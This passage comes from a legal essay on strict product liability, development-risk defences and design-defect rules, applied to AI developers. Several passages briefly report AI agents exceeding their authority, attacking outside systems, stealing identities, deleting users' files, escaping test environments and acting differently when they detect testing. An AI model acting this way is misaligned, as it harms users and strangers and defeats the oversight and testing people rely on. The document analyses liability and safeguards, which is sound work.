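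Carl Anderson was an electrician who had worked near asbestos insulation at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard between 1941 and 1976. In his case, *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp*, the court had to decide whether the same rule applied outside medicine. Panelli (1991) held that it did, so a company may defend itself by showing that nobody knew or could have known of the risk with the science of the time. Without that defence, he wrote, a manufacturer would become the "virtual insurer" of its product's safe use, since anyone hurt by an unlabelled product could collect. Companies might also try to escape liability by printing warnings so broad that they were useless.

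The insurer comparison is somewhat exaggerated. Even under *Beshada*, a worker had to prove that asbestos caused the disease and that the missing warning made a difference. The maker of a useful drug would also avoid liability if a reasonable company that knew every risk would have sold it with the same label. But warnings cost so little that few products without one would pass this test, so Panelli's fear had some basis.

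Panelli insisted that his version of strict liability was still stricter than negligence. If a company's own tests find no danger but the scientific community has found one, the company might reasonably trust its own results and escape a negligence claim. Under his rule it must still warn, because it is held to the best generally recognised knowledge of the time. But unlike in New Jersey, the injured person has to prove that the risk was known or knowable.

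Justice Mosk, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, saw little practical difference between the majority's rule and negligence. He also accused his colleagues of extending *Brown* too far. That decision had depended on the special value of medicines, which save lives and which the public needs at affordable prices, and he saw no such case for asbestos. His criticism is fair, because a judge who fears losing useful inventions should consider how useful they are, and the majority didn't do this before applying a rule designed for medicines to insulation.

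Justice Broussard, who joined the majority, suggested that plaintiffs might avoid the new rule by arguing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which California also allows. In an earlier case, a woman who developed toxic shock syndrome from tampons had relied on that argument, and the trial judge did not have to tell the jury about unknowable dangers. Broussard thought the state of scientific knowledge might be irrelevant to such a claim. The majority did not decide the question.

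### Massachusetts, the Restatement and what survives

By 1991 only a small minority of states held companies liable for unknowable dangers. Panelli counted Louisiana, Missouri, Pennsylvania and Washington among the places where courts had done so. Massachusetts had taken the same position in 1984, in a decision that cited *Beshada* with approval. Its highest court abandoned that position in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1998), a case about silicone breast implants. Companies there no longer have to warn of risks they could not reasonably have foreseen or discovered through reasonable testing. The plaintiff in *Vassallo* still won because the jury had also found negligence.

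The American Law Institute took a similar position in the Restatement (Third), published the same year. Its rule on warnings covers only foreseeable risks, and it treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed.

*Beshada* still matters in New Jersey asbestos cases. Arthur Whelan said he had breathed asbestos dust while working on products made by Ford, Crown Boiler and other companies. The companies replied that much of the dust came from replacement parts made by others. In *Arthur G. Whelan v. Armstrong International, Inc*, Albin (2020) wrote for a five-to-two majority that the companies could still be liable for failing to warn about those parts if their products needed asbestos replacements to keep working. He set out *Beshada*'s three reasons from 1982, including the incentive to invest in safety research, as principles that guide asbestos cases.

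This shows that the court has not abandoned its old reasoning, but it is weak support for applying that reasoning elsewhere. The court did not need to decide in 2020 whether the dangers of asbestos had been unknowable. Albin also explained that older judge-made law governed the case because New Jersey's product liability statute exempts environmental harms, which include most workplace asbestos claims. A claim about software almost certainly would not be exempt. For other products, *Feldman* is the better guide to New Jersey law.

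### Page, Wade and Henderson

Scholars disagreed about *Beshada* from the start. Page (1983), in *Generic Product Risks*, gave it a qualified defence. He thought strict liability for unknown dangers would give manufacturers a modest incentive to improve safety and would honour consumers' reasonable expectations. He thought the safety gain was too small to justify the rule by itself.

Page found weaknesses in all three of the court's reasons. Manufacturers can nearly always spread a loss better than the people they injure, so loss spreading would justify making them pay for every accident involving their products. Juries already decide difficult technical questions in negligence cases, so he gave only some weight to the difficulty of deciding what was knowable. On research, he accepted that a company cannot work out how much to spend on finding a danger if it has no idea the danger exists.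 He expected liability to be more useful when a company suspects a danger, or knows of one but not how serious it is.

Page also made an argument for strict liability that applies even when the danger was knowable. Negligence is hard to prove, and an injured person who needs money quickly may accept a poor settlement. A company that expects to escape some of its liability in this way will spend too little on safety, even on precautions that the law requires. Strict liability would raise its spending towards the right level. If he is right, much of the rule's benefit would come from cases where the company could have known of the danger but nobody could prove it.

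Wade, whose formula the court had relied on, opposed the decision. He explained in 1983 that he had meant courts to assume knowledge of manufacturing flaws, not of dangers that science had yet to discover. In a passage Panelli quotes, Wade asked how anyone could calculate an insurance premium for an unknowable hazard, and whether insurers would cover it at all. Loss spreading is a poor reason to make the manufacturer pay if it can't insure against the danger any better than the victim can.

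James Henderson, another critic, raised two problems that Page discusses. The first is that the company has already sold the product by the time anyone discovers the danger, so it can recover the cost of liability only by charging more for other products, which may be safe. Page replied that competition would usually prevent this, and that the money would come out of profits or loans instead. For future products, the company could include the cost of insurance in the price from the start, if it could get insurance.

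Henderson also worried that companies would stop testing products already on the market, because the results might help people sue. Page answered that avoiding tests protects a company only if the harm stays hidden permanently. Regulators, doctors and competitors may discover it anyway, and a company that finds out first can recall the product or warn its customers before its liability grows. His answer is convincing for a drug that causes visible symptoms, but less so when the company holds nearly all the evidence, as an AI developer may when its records are the only way to trace what an agent did.

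### Spending on dangers nobody has identified

The strongest argument against *Beshada* is that people cannot guard against something they have no reason to expect. But a company can pay for general testing without having a specific danger in mind.

Suppose a company plans twenty new products. In its experience, one product in twenty has a hidden danger that eventually does $200 million of harm, but it can't tell in advance which product or what kind of danger. Existing tests would cost $1 million per product and catch a quarter of such dangers before the sale. Testing all twenty products would cost $20 million and prevent an expected $50 million of harm, so the company would buy the tests if it had to pay for that harm.

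This is a good answer to the claim that liability can have no effect, but it does not show that *Beshada* is better than *Feldman*. A company subject to *Feldman* also has to pay for harm from dangers that reasonable tests would have revealed, so it would buy the same tests.

The rules differ when the test still has to be invented. Suppose another $20 million of research would produce a method that catches a further quarter of the hidden dangers. Under *Beshada*, the company would save an expected $50 million in damages, for a net gain of $30 million before the cost of running the new test. Under *Feldman*, it owes nothing for dangers that only an uninvented test could reveal, so it would lose the $20 million it spent on research. As with safety research under negligence, success could also raise the standard the company has to meet.

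Wade's question about premiums applies to this example too, because the company needs to know that one product in twenty is dangerous. A drug company with a long history could make a reasonable estimate of that rate. A company with an entirely new kind of product would be guessing, and a single disaster on the scale of asbestos could exceed all its other losses combined.

Delay weakens the incentive further. Some of the asbestos workers became ill decades after they first handled the material. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a company could cover a $200 million bill due in forty years by setting aside about $28 million today. The managers who decide whether to pay for research will have retired long before then, and the company may not survive to pay the bill. Seven weeks after the *Beshada* decision, the largest asbestos producer in the Western world filed for bankruptcy, and Page notes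 that the company gave the projected cost of asbestos lawsuits as the main reason.

So the court was probably right that liability can lead companies to fund some research into unknown dangers, but the effect is likely to be small where the harm is slow, rare and unlike anything before it. The California court's fear could also be right, since a company could test each product more thoroughly and launch fewer of them. Neither court had data on the size of either effect, so studies of industries that faced such liability are a better guide than the courts' opinions.

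### How far the precedent reaches AI

Ignorance is seldom an AI developer's best defence. OpenAI has measured and published how often its models misbehave. A company that sells an agent after the break-ins of 2026 can hardly claim that nobody could have known an agent might attack an outside computer system. These dangers count as known even under the rule in *Feldman* or *Anderson*, so a claimant does not need *Beshada* on this point.

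A developer might still argue that it knew of the general danger but not the particular one. For example, it may know that agents sometimes ignore limits without knowing that its new model will do so by stealing identities. Panelli wrote of a "particular risk", which gives this argument some support. *Feldman* is less helpful to the developer, because complaints and early studies can create a duty to warn before anyone has proved the connection. Experiments on mice and reports of stained teeth in children who had taken massive doses were at least arguably enough to require Lederle to investigate.

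The date at which a court assesses a maker's knowledge also matters. The trial judge in *Feldman* looked at what Lederle knew in 1960, when the child first took the drug, and overlooked what it had learned by 1962. AI developers often learn about a model from complaints and monitoring while people are using it, so a developer that did not know of a danger at release may know of it a month later. A drug company could only write to doctors and hope they read the letter, but a developer that runs the model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it at once.

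Some AI dangers may still be unknowable at release, such as failures that first arise in the most advanced models or that do not appear when a model recognises a test. *Feldman* would protect a developer that could prove it had tested as an expert should. Liability under *Beshada* would instead give the developer a reason to invent tests that a model cannot recognise. This research argument may suit AI better than asbestos, because AI harm can appear within weeks, while the company and its managers are still there to pay for it. But few American courts would apply the *Beshada* rule today.

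For a known danger, these cases require only a warning. That may be enough for a customer who can stop using the product or supervise it more closely, but it doesn't help a stranger whose identity an AI agent steals, because the stranger never sees the warning. An older rule, comment k of the Restatement (Second), which Schreiber quotes, could protect the developer further. It covers products that nobody yet knows how to make safe, such as the early rabies vaccine. A seller who prepares such a product properly and warns of its dangers is not strictly liable for a known risk that seems reasonable given the benefits. But rabies was invariably fatal, and a developer would find it much harder to show that the public needs an agent that runs internet businesses.

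In *Beshada*, the New Jersey Supreme Court expressly declined to say whether its reasoning applied to safety devices that nobody had invented when the company sold the product. It thought unknowable hazards and uninvented safety devices were very similar but might differ. Page asked why liability would encourage companies to discover dangers but not to invent ways of removing them. He could find no good distinction, yet there was widespread agreement that a company should not be strictly liable for lacking technology that did not exist.

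The argument that strict liability encourages research is stronger for missing safeguards than for unknown dangers. A developer that knows its agents exceed their authority knows what to investigate, can measure its progress and can estimate the damages it would avoid, so the objection that nobody can respond to an unforeseen danger does not apply. Even Henderson, according to Page, accepted that strict liability might well stimulate technology that reduces a risk, because it can give its inventor a competitive advantage.

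## The European defence for undiscoverable defects

In Europe, legislators rather than judges, as in the United States, decided whether a company should pay for a danger that nobody could have discovered. They did so in the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which each member state had to write into its own law. The directive made producers liable for harm from defective products even if they had taken reasonable care. But it also gave them the development-risk defence, under which a producer owes nothing if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time it put the product into circulation could not have revealed the defect.

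Work on the Directive began around 1970, after the thalidomide scandal. The European Commission, which proposes European laws, first suggested that producers should pay even for unknown defects. *A & Others v National Blood Authority & Others* (2001), an English judgment that traces the drafting, quotes both sides of the argument. In 1979 an advisory committee warned that insurance against unforeseeable risks would probably be expensive, which could inhibit innovation. Later that year the Commission observed that excluding such risks from liability would leave consumers to bear them. The legislators compromised by including the defence and letting each member state opt out of it.

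### Which knowledge counts

Britain worded the defence differently in its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which required a producer to show that a producer of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The Commission took Britain to court because it thought this wording turned strict liability into negligence by letting a company excuse itself by pointing to the usual precautions in its industry.

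In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice interpreted the defence narrowly. The producer's actual knowledge and its industry's safety standards are irrelevant. The producer must show that even the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. Britain still won, because the Commission had not found any British judgment that applied the Act wrongly, and the Act required courts to follow the Directive.

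The court left the meaning of "accessible" to later cases. Its adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, had suggested that one isolated scientific opinion could make a risk foreseeable. But he would not hold a European manufacturer responsible for missing a study that a researcher in Manchuria had published in Chinese in a local journal.

Few AI papers are as obscure as the article in the Manchurian journal. A researcher who posts a convincing account of a new failure in English could deprive every developer of the defence within days. It is harder to say whether findings that a company keeps to itself have the same effect. Burton, the judge in the 2001 English case, thought unpublished research inside a company's laboratory might be a better example of inaccessible knowledge than the Manchurian journal, though he did not have to decide. If he was right, a developer that conceals a failure preserves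 the defence for its rivals, whose models may have the same problem.

### Infected blood

In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), 114 people sued in the Queen's Bench Division over hepatitis C they had caught from blood or blood products on or after 1 March 1988. Doctors knew that transfusions carried this risk, but for much of the period nobody could avoid it, because scientists had not yet identified the virus or had no test for it. The blood authorities also had to keep supplying hospitals.

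The authorities argued that the public could expect them only to take the precautions available, not to supply perfectly clean blood. Burton disagreed, because patients expected safe blood and their doctors had rarely told them otherwise. He held that whether a product was defective did not depend on whether the producer could have avoided the danger. Nor did it depend on the cost of precautions or the product's benefit to society, except where these helped to show that an informed public had accepted the risk.

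One of Burton's reasons bears directly on safety research. The claimants' barrister had pointed out that if a producer could plead that a precaution was impracticable, a court might have to ask whether earlier or different research would have solved the problem. Burton thought the Directive was meant to spare injured people that kind of investigation. legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, which reproduces much of the judgment, also includes a German handbook's statement that, in extreme cases, a company that cannot make its product safe enough has to stop making it.

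The authorities then relied on the development-risk defence. They admitted knowing that some blood was infected, but said no available knowledge could have revealed which bags were. The claimants replied that the defence covered only dangers that were unknown in blood generally. Burton found the Directive's wording inconclusive, so he decided the point on the Directive's purpose. He reasoned that a producer that knows of a risk and keeps supplying the product must accept responsibility for the injuries, through insurance or otherwise, even if it cannot tell which items are dangerous.

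A producer might still use the defence for the first defective item, before anyone knew of the problem, but after that the danger is known.

### Failures known in general but not in particular

AI developers are in much the same position as the blood authorities. OpenAI knows that its agents sometimes exceed their authority, but it can't tell which customer's task will go wrong. On Burton's reasoning, the development-risk defence would not protect OpenAI. Arguing that nobody understands why the agents do this would not help either, since the blood authorities lost even for the period before anyone had identified the virus.

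The argument about individual items is even weaker for AI. Each bag of blood came from a different donor, so most bags were safe, whereas every copy of a model has the same dangerous tendency, even if that tendency rarely causes harm. A developer that has measured the tendency in testing has discovered the defect in the product it sells.

The developer might do better to argue that its product is not defective. Burton agreed that people may knowingly accept a risk, as they do with alcohol. Most users have probably heard that chatbots make things up, so a court could decide that they were not entitled to expect perfect accuracy. The developer would find it much harder to argue that the public has accepted agents that destroy people's files. A technical report that only specialists read may put the developer in the worst position, because it proves that the danger was known without changing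 what the public expects. Burton treated the doctors' knowledge of hepatitis this way.

Other courts may be more lenient with developers. The judgment came from a single trial judge, and British decisions do not bind courts in the European Union. Infected blood also differed from what the producer meant to supply, so Burton did not need to decide how to treat a product whose intended design is dangerous. The scholar Jane Stapleton, whom he discusses, believed that the Directive rarely demanded more than negligence law in practice. Another scholar, Stoppa, thought judges would have to weigh risks against benefits when assessing complex designs. If they do so for AI, the lack of any known safeguard could help a developer argue that its model was not defective.

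### The new Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The new directive originally covered products that reached the market after that date, and the old law covered those that reached it before, so neither covered products launched that day. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May by changing the new directive's starting point to "after 8 December 2026".

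The European Union's new law, the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), classes software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, name AI systems and include software used over the internet. They treat the developer as the manufacturer and state that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. They add that listing possible side effects does not make a defective product safe. The law does not cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

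Injured people will find it easier to prove their cases. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the developer refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product lacks record-keeping features that the law requires. This reduces the incentive to keep poor records. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

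Under the 1985 law, the defence depended on what science could reveal when the producer put the product into circulation. The new version refers to knowledge at that time "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, whether or not it does so. A developer that runs a model on its own servers therefore keeps control until it withdraws the model.

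Because of the word "or", a developer could claim that it need only prove the defect was undiscoverable at release. That reading would make the added words about the period of control almost pointless, and the recital that explains the defence mentions only that period. A court will probably expect the developer to keep up with the science for as long as it can update the model.

An update also counts as a substantial modification if it gives an agent a new purpose that the original risk assessment did not foresee and makes the agent more dangerous. The law then treats the updated agent as a new product, and the ordinary ten-year limit on claims starts again.

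Member states keep some freedom to exclude the defence. A state that already excludes it may continue to do so if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A new exclusion must apply to specific categories of product, which could plausibly include AI agents. It must also serve a public interest and go no further than necessary, and the state must wait up to six months for the Commission's non-binding opinion. But no state may cap a developer's liability under the Directive, so Trout's proposal for capped liability would need separate European legislation, at least for the harms the Directive covers.

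Under the Directive, people can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. Companies cannot claim, so Hugging Face would get nothing under the Directive for a break-in like the one in July 2026. People cannot claim for purely financial losses alone, which probably excludes much of the harm from an agent that steals identities. Victims may still sue under national law, often by proving negligence. The Directive adds little incentive to look for safeguards against these failures, however strict it is about the harms it covers.

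### A failure discovered six months after release

A hypothetical company releases an AI agent on 1 February 2027 to tidy people's home computers. It runs the agent on its own servers and updates it every few weeks. After several days of continuous work, the agent sometimes permanently deletes family photographs. This does €1 million of harm a month, but customers assume they deleted the pictures themselves, and no existing test could reveal the fault. On 1 August, a university researcher publishes a test that can. The company takes two months to repair the agent.

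The company will probably have to pay for photographs lost in August and September, because the defect was discoverable by then and the agent was still under the company's control. The two months the repair took do not excuse the company, even if its engineers worked as fast as they could, because the defence concerns whether anyone could discover a defect, not whether anyone could fix it.

The photographs lost before August are a harder case. Their owners can still sue, since the three-year limit starts only when they know, or should know, about the loss, the defect and who is responsible. The company will reply that nobody could have found the defect when the photographs disappeared. The owners could answer that the agent was still under the company's control in August, when somebody found the defect. The wording allows this argument, but it would make the developer of an online model liable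 for almost any defect that came to light while the model was in use. A court would more likely consider whether the defect was discoverable at the time of each loss.

The choice matters for research. Suppose the company could have invented the same method itself and found the fault on 1 April, again taking two months to repair it. Customers would have lost €4 million of photographs instead of €8 million. The company's damages depend on how courts read the defence:

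| Knowledge that defeats the defence | Damages if the company finds the fault in April (€m) | Damages if the researcher finds it in August (€m) |
|---|---|---|
| Only knowledge at release | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge at the time of each loss | 2 | 2 |
| Any knowledge gained while the company has control | 4 | 8 |

On the middle reading, which seems the most likely, the company has good reason to repair a fault once someone finds it. Each month of delay costs the company €1 million, the same amount it costs customers. If no repair were known and the company expected to keep selling the agent for another ten months, a project with an even chance of finding a repair immediately would be worth up to €5 million to the company.

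But the company pays for two months of harm whether or not it finds the fault early, so it would not recover what it spends on inventing the method, even though an April discovery would save customers €4 million. If nobody else was going to find the fault, finding it would create €2 million of liability for the company. As under the American rule in *Feldman*, the company can't protect itself by neglecting existing tests, but it has no reason to invent a better one.

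On the strictest reading, the company would save €4 million by finding the fault in April. The figures would be the same in a member state that excluded the defence. Even then, the company benefits only if someone else would otherwise have exposed the fault. Economists would expect liability by hindsight to have the same weakness.

A company that found the fault in April might also say nothing and keep selling the product. It could argue that its own secret research was not accessible knowledge, and one recital gives this some support by excluding what the company actually knew. No court has yet interpreted the new wording, but the argument seems weak because the knowledge was plainly accessible to the company. The company would also have to prove the defence, which would be difficult if it refused to disclose its test results.

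Under the Directive, releasing an update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so the company can correct the agent without conceding every claim over lost photographs.

The rule therefore makes outside researchers unusually important. Once they publish a fault, every developer whose model has it is exposed to liability and so has a reason to find a repair. Governments that want earlier discoveries could pay independent testers, since developers have little to gain from finding a fault first.

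## Court decisions on design defects: proving a safer alternative for an AI model

Under the new European directive, the company whose agent deleted family photographs would probably have to pay for the later losses, even though its engineers were still looking for a fix. In many American courts, the owners of the photographs would first have to describe a safer agent that the company could have sold instead. If nobody knows how to build one, the owners may lose even if the agent deletes things often.

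How much a plaintiff must prove about a safer alternative design depends on the state. The state's rule also affects research, because in some states a developer has a complete defence if no safer design was available.

### The reasonable alternative design rule

The American Law Institute put the requirement in section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third)*. A design is defective if the company could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and if omitting it makes the product "not reasonably safe". The claimant has to prove that the alternative was feasible when the company sold the product, that it would have prevented or reduced the claimant's own injury, and that it would not have made the product much less useful or far more expensive. The claimant doesn't have to build a prototype or show that anyone has sold such a design. An expert's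 evidence is enough if it shows that the company could practically have adopted the design at the time.

Under New Jersey Courts' standard jury instruction, *5.40D-3 Design Defect* (1999), jurors decide whether the safety gained from the claimant's proposed change would have outweighed its disadvantages, including lost usefulness and any new dangers. According to the notes for judges, which draw on the *Restatement*, an alternative must make the product safer overall, so a change that would have protected the claimant but injured more people elsewhere doesn't count. More than one design can also be reasonably safe, so a company isn't liable merely because it didn't choose the best one.

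The *Restatement* recognises a narrow exception for manifestly unreasonable designs. A court may find a product defective even if there is no safer alternative, when the product is very dangerous and has almost no use. Its example is an exploding cigar that sets fire to a man's beard. Few AI products would qualify. An agent that runs a business for its customers, for example, is useful to them even if it occasionally defrauds somebody else.

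Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, calls the requirement to prove a safer alternative especially demanding and says few states have adopted it. Most courts instead use some form of risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. The difference is smaller in practice, because a safer alternative is usually the best evidence that the dangers were unnecessary. A New Jersey appeals court has said that most claims will depend on a safer alternative even under the older, broader test.

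### Barker: making the company justify its design

California gives claimants more help. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), a case about an accident with a high-lift loader, the state's Supreme Court allowed claimants to prove a design defect in either of two ways. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. The jury considers whether a safer design was feasible, along with its cost and drawbacks, but the claimant doesn't have to produce one.

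The consumer-expectations test seems well suited to a known hazard with no known remedy, but courts restrict its use. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited it to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Jurors could probably judge a case in which an agent asked to tidy a computer deleted the family photographs, since the user would expect to keep them. New Jersey's jury instructions give the similar example of a cyclist who expects the brakes to hold. But jurors would need experts to tell them how reliably a model should resist hostile text on a web page, and they would then weigh the design's risks against its benefits. New Jersey tells its judges to use the consumer-expectations test only rarely.

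If nobody has studied whether a safer model was possible, the burden of proof determines which side the missing evidence hurts. Under section 2(b), the claimant has no alternative to offer and loses. Under California's risk-benefit test, the developer has to justify its design, so it would be the one short of evidence. It could still win by showing that the model was very useful and that competent people had looked for something safer without success.

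### O'Brien and the New Jersey legislature

The New Jersey Supreme Court went further in *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp.* (1983). Gary O'Brien dived into an above-ground swimming pool, his hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom, and he hit his head. His expert thought latex would have been less slippery but knew of no above-ground pool lined with anything but vinyl. The court held that a jury could find the pool defective if its dangers outweighed its usefulness, even if there was no other way to make one. Justice Schreiber, who wrote the *Feldman* opinion the following year, objected that this was absolute liability and that juries were not equipped to impose it.

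The state legislature largely took his side in 1987. New Jersey Courts' *5.40D-4 Design Defect* (1999) reproduces the statute, under which a manufacturer is not liable if no practical and technically feasible alternative existed when the product left its control. To count, the alternative must have been able to prevent the harm without substantially impairing what the product was for. A judge can set this defence aside only after finding three things by clear and convincing evidence:

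- The product is egregiously unsafe or ultra-hazardous.
- Ordinary users can't be expected to know its risks, or it threatens serious injury to other people.
- It has little or no usefulness.

An AI agent that steals strangers' identities might meet the first two conditions, but it would almost certainly fail the third because its customers buy it for ordinary work.

The change in the law reversed the incentive to do research. Take the system from the worked example, which causes $100 million of harm a year, and suppose that it is worth only $90 million to its customers, all of which the developer collects. No safer design exists yet. Under *O'Brien*, a jury should find the system defective, so the developer would lose $10 million a year by selling it and would do better to withdraw it. The $30 million project offers an even chance of a $5 million safeguard that cuts the harm to $20 million.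 The system would then do more good than harm, and the developer could sell it without paying damages. Its expected gain from the research, in millions of dollars, is:

0.5 × (90 − 5) − 30 = 12.5

This is more than the $2.5 million that society would gain, because the developer would no longer pay for the remaining $20 million of harm. Under the 1987 statute, the developer already collects $90 million and owes nothing, so it would lose whatever it spent on research, as it does under negligence.

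*O'Brien* has this effect only on products that do more harm than good. If the system were worth $150 million, a jury could reasonably decide that its benefits outweighed its dangers, and the developer would not be liable under either rule.

### When nobody has looked for an alternative

Where the law requires claimants to prove a feasible alternative design, they have fewer alternatives to cite if the industry has done little safety research. Suppose an agent deleted people's photographs by mistake. If several developers had already published ways to prevent this, the owners could cite the cheapest. If no developer had studied the problem, the owners' expert would have to devise a solution. The first developer to discover a safeguard would therefore create evidence that claimants could use against it and its rivals.

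The rule leaves some room for argument, because a design can be feasible before anybody has made it. According to a note in New Jersey's instructions, design cases often turn on whether the company should have developed an alternative. A court might well call a new design feasible if an expert, using methods available when the developer released the model, could find a remedy for the failure that injured the claimant as quickly and cheaply as Chen and colleagues' automated researchers found theirs.

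The expert would need access to the model, which the developer would probably resist, and a test for the failure. The argument is therefore much weaker for failures that nobody can measure, as is a duty to do research.

The burden of proof helps the claimant a little. In *Cavanaugh v. Skil Corp.* (2000), which New Jersey's instructions summarise, the state's Supreme Court required a company that relies on the statutory defence to prove that the technology of the time permitted no reasonably safer design. A developer that never looked for a safer design may find this difficult to prove. A developer can't use the defence by arguing only that a known filter was too expensive, because the filter existed. But the claimant must first put forward a reasonable alternative.

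It is also unclear when an online model leaves its maker's control. A lawn mower does so when it leaves the factory or the shop. A developer that runs a model on its own servers arguably never gives up control. If so, a safeguard discovered after the release but before the injury would count. The developer would argue that its control ended with each sale. The statute's wording suits physical goods and doesn't settle the point.

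In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) argues that the lack of knowledge about AI is a reason to allow product claims, because lawsuits bring out information about uncertain risks and ways to reduce them while regulators are still working out what to require. She compares AI to prescription drugs, whose makers keep monitoring side effects partly because patients can sue. Her argument is convincing about revealing dangers, since a court can make a company hand over its records, but less so about finding missing safeguards if the claimant must already have found one to win.

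### A filter on what the model produces

Claimants against AI developers can propose safer alternatives even when nobody knows how to train a better-behaved model. The most obvious is an output filter, a classifier that checks a model's answers before they reach anyone. A claimant can prove that a filter is feasible by showing that the developer already uses one for another purpose.

Matthew and Maria Raine, who sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, allege that the company uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died after coming off her medication, make a similar comparison. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After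 ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports their claim that OpenAI's published rules for its models let users override its guidance on medical advice but not its ban on reproducing copyrighted text.

If these allegations are true, they show that OpenAI can enforce a firm rule, but they are weaker evidence that it can tell when the rule should apply. A program can compare an answer with the text of a known book, but a plan for suicide may emerge over months of conversation about other things. Medication is easier to recognise than such a plan because drugs and doses have names.

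The claimant can run a filter over the saved conversation to help prove that it would have prevented the injury. This is easier than in most product cases, where experts have to reconstruct an accident from the wreckage. But blocking an answer may not prevent a death. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* quotes OpenAI's reply to the Raines, in which the company says that ChatGPT refused many of Adam's queries about self-harm and directed him towards help more than 100 times. His parents may therefore need to show that a firmer response, such as ending the conversation, would have made a difference. Proving that a filter would have prevented the harm is usually simpler with an agent, since a filter that blocks a bank transfer stops the money from moving.

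Usefulness depends mainly on how many harmless requests a filter blocks. In a hypothetical case, a model handles a billion requests a year worth $1 each and causes 50 incidents costing $2 million each. A filter would prevent 90 per cent of the incidents and cost $10 million to run.

| | 2% of requests wrongly blocked ($m) | 10% of requests wrongly blocked ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 90 | 90 |
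| Cost of running the filter | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the harmless requests lost | 20 | 100 |
| Net benefit | 60 | −20 |

The break-even error rate is 8 per cent, so the filter passes the risk-utility test at 2 per cent and fails at 10 per cent. Each side's expert would therefore concentrate on the error rate. The claimant might also propose a second check that costs $20 million and releases three-quarters of the requests the filter wrongly blocks. Even at the 10 per cent rate, the total cost would then be $55 million ($10 million for the filter, $20 million for the second check and $25 million for the remaining errors), which is less than the $90 million of harm prevented.

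As under negligence, successful research can add to the developer's costs. If research cut a filter's error rate from 10 to 2 per cent, the developer would have to install the filter, which it could previously leave out. This would cost $30 million a year, including the lost requests.

At the lower error rate, a filter that prevented only 40 per cent of the incidents would pass the test. A claimant would then have the same difficulty proving causation as one who blames a developer for not doing research, unless the developer had kept the conversation so that an expert could rerun it with the filter.

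### Limits on what an agent can do

In a case about an AI agent, a claimant could propose a safer design in which a person must approve every irreversible action, such as deleting files or sending money. Ordinary software can block the action until it is approved, whatever the model outputs, so feasibility is easy to prove. This makes it a stronger alternative than the written policy in OpenAI's tests, which relied on the agent to stop itself and hardly reduced Astra's harmful outcomes.

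The claimant must then show that the harmful step would have triggered a request for approval and that the user would probably have refused it. Almost anyone would refuse a request to delete ten thousand photographs, but people might well approve a series of small steps towards an identity theft, or approve everything out of habit. An expert could test this by mixing the harmful request with fifty routine ones and counting how many users caught it. The expert could also measure how much time the approvals take. An agent could ask three questions a day and stay mostly as useful, but asking one every minute would defeat its purpose.

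Narrower tool access is an even simpler change, because the developer or its customer only has to withhold a permission. It is also the most reliable way to prevent a particular injury. An agent that can't make payments won't empty a bank account unless it gets around the restriction, as OpenAI's agents got around the limits of their test environment when they escaped it in July 2026.

The difficulty is showing that a safer design would still be useful. New Jersey's jury instructions quote the state Supreme Court's observation in *Roberts v. Rich Foods* (1995) that exposed blades are indispensable to knives but not to lawn mowers. Similarly, a shopping agent needs internet access, but an agent that tidies a home computer may not. Claimants will do better to propose a modest restriction, such as a spending limit or a list of approved websites, because they can then measure how many ordinary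 tasks the agent still completes.

OpenAI has found it hard to make an agent persistent without making it more likely to exceed its limits. A developer might therefore argue that the danger is inherent in a useful agent. Even if that is true of the model, the product could still have a safer design, because software around the model can restrain it without making it less persistent.

The claimant also has to sue the right company. A business that adapts a model often chooses the model's tools and approval steps. Sharkey argues that the original developer, like a component supplier, can still be liable when it can foresee what others will build. But the safer alternative has to be a change to that developer's own part of the system, such as permissions that are off by default.

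### An earlier model, a rival's model or no model

If the developer's previous model was safer, the claimant can propose it as the alternative. It was feasible, because the company sold it. To prove that it would have prevented the injury, an expert could give both models the same task many times. If the new model caused the harm in 20 of 1,000 runs and the old one in 2, the old one would have avoided about 90% of the risk. The runs would have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange when models can detect that they are being tested.

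The developer will reply that the old model was less useful, so the claimant will need evidence that the old model could do the customer's job. The claimant must also show that the old model was safer overall, which is hard when tests disagree, as they did about GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. A person injured by Astra in a cyberattack could cite the UK AI Security Institute's results, and OpenAI could answer that returning to the old model would cause more injuries of other kinds.

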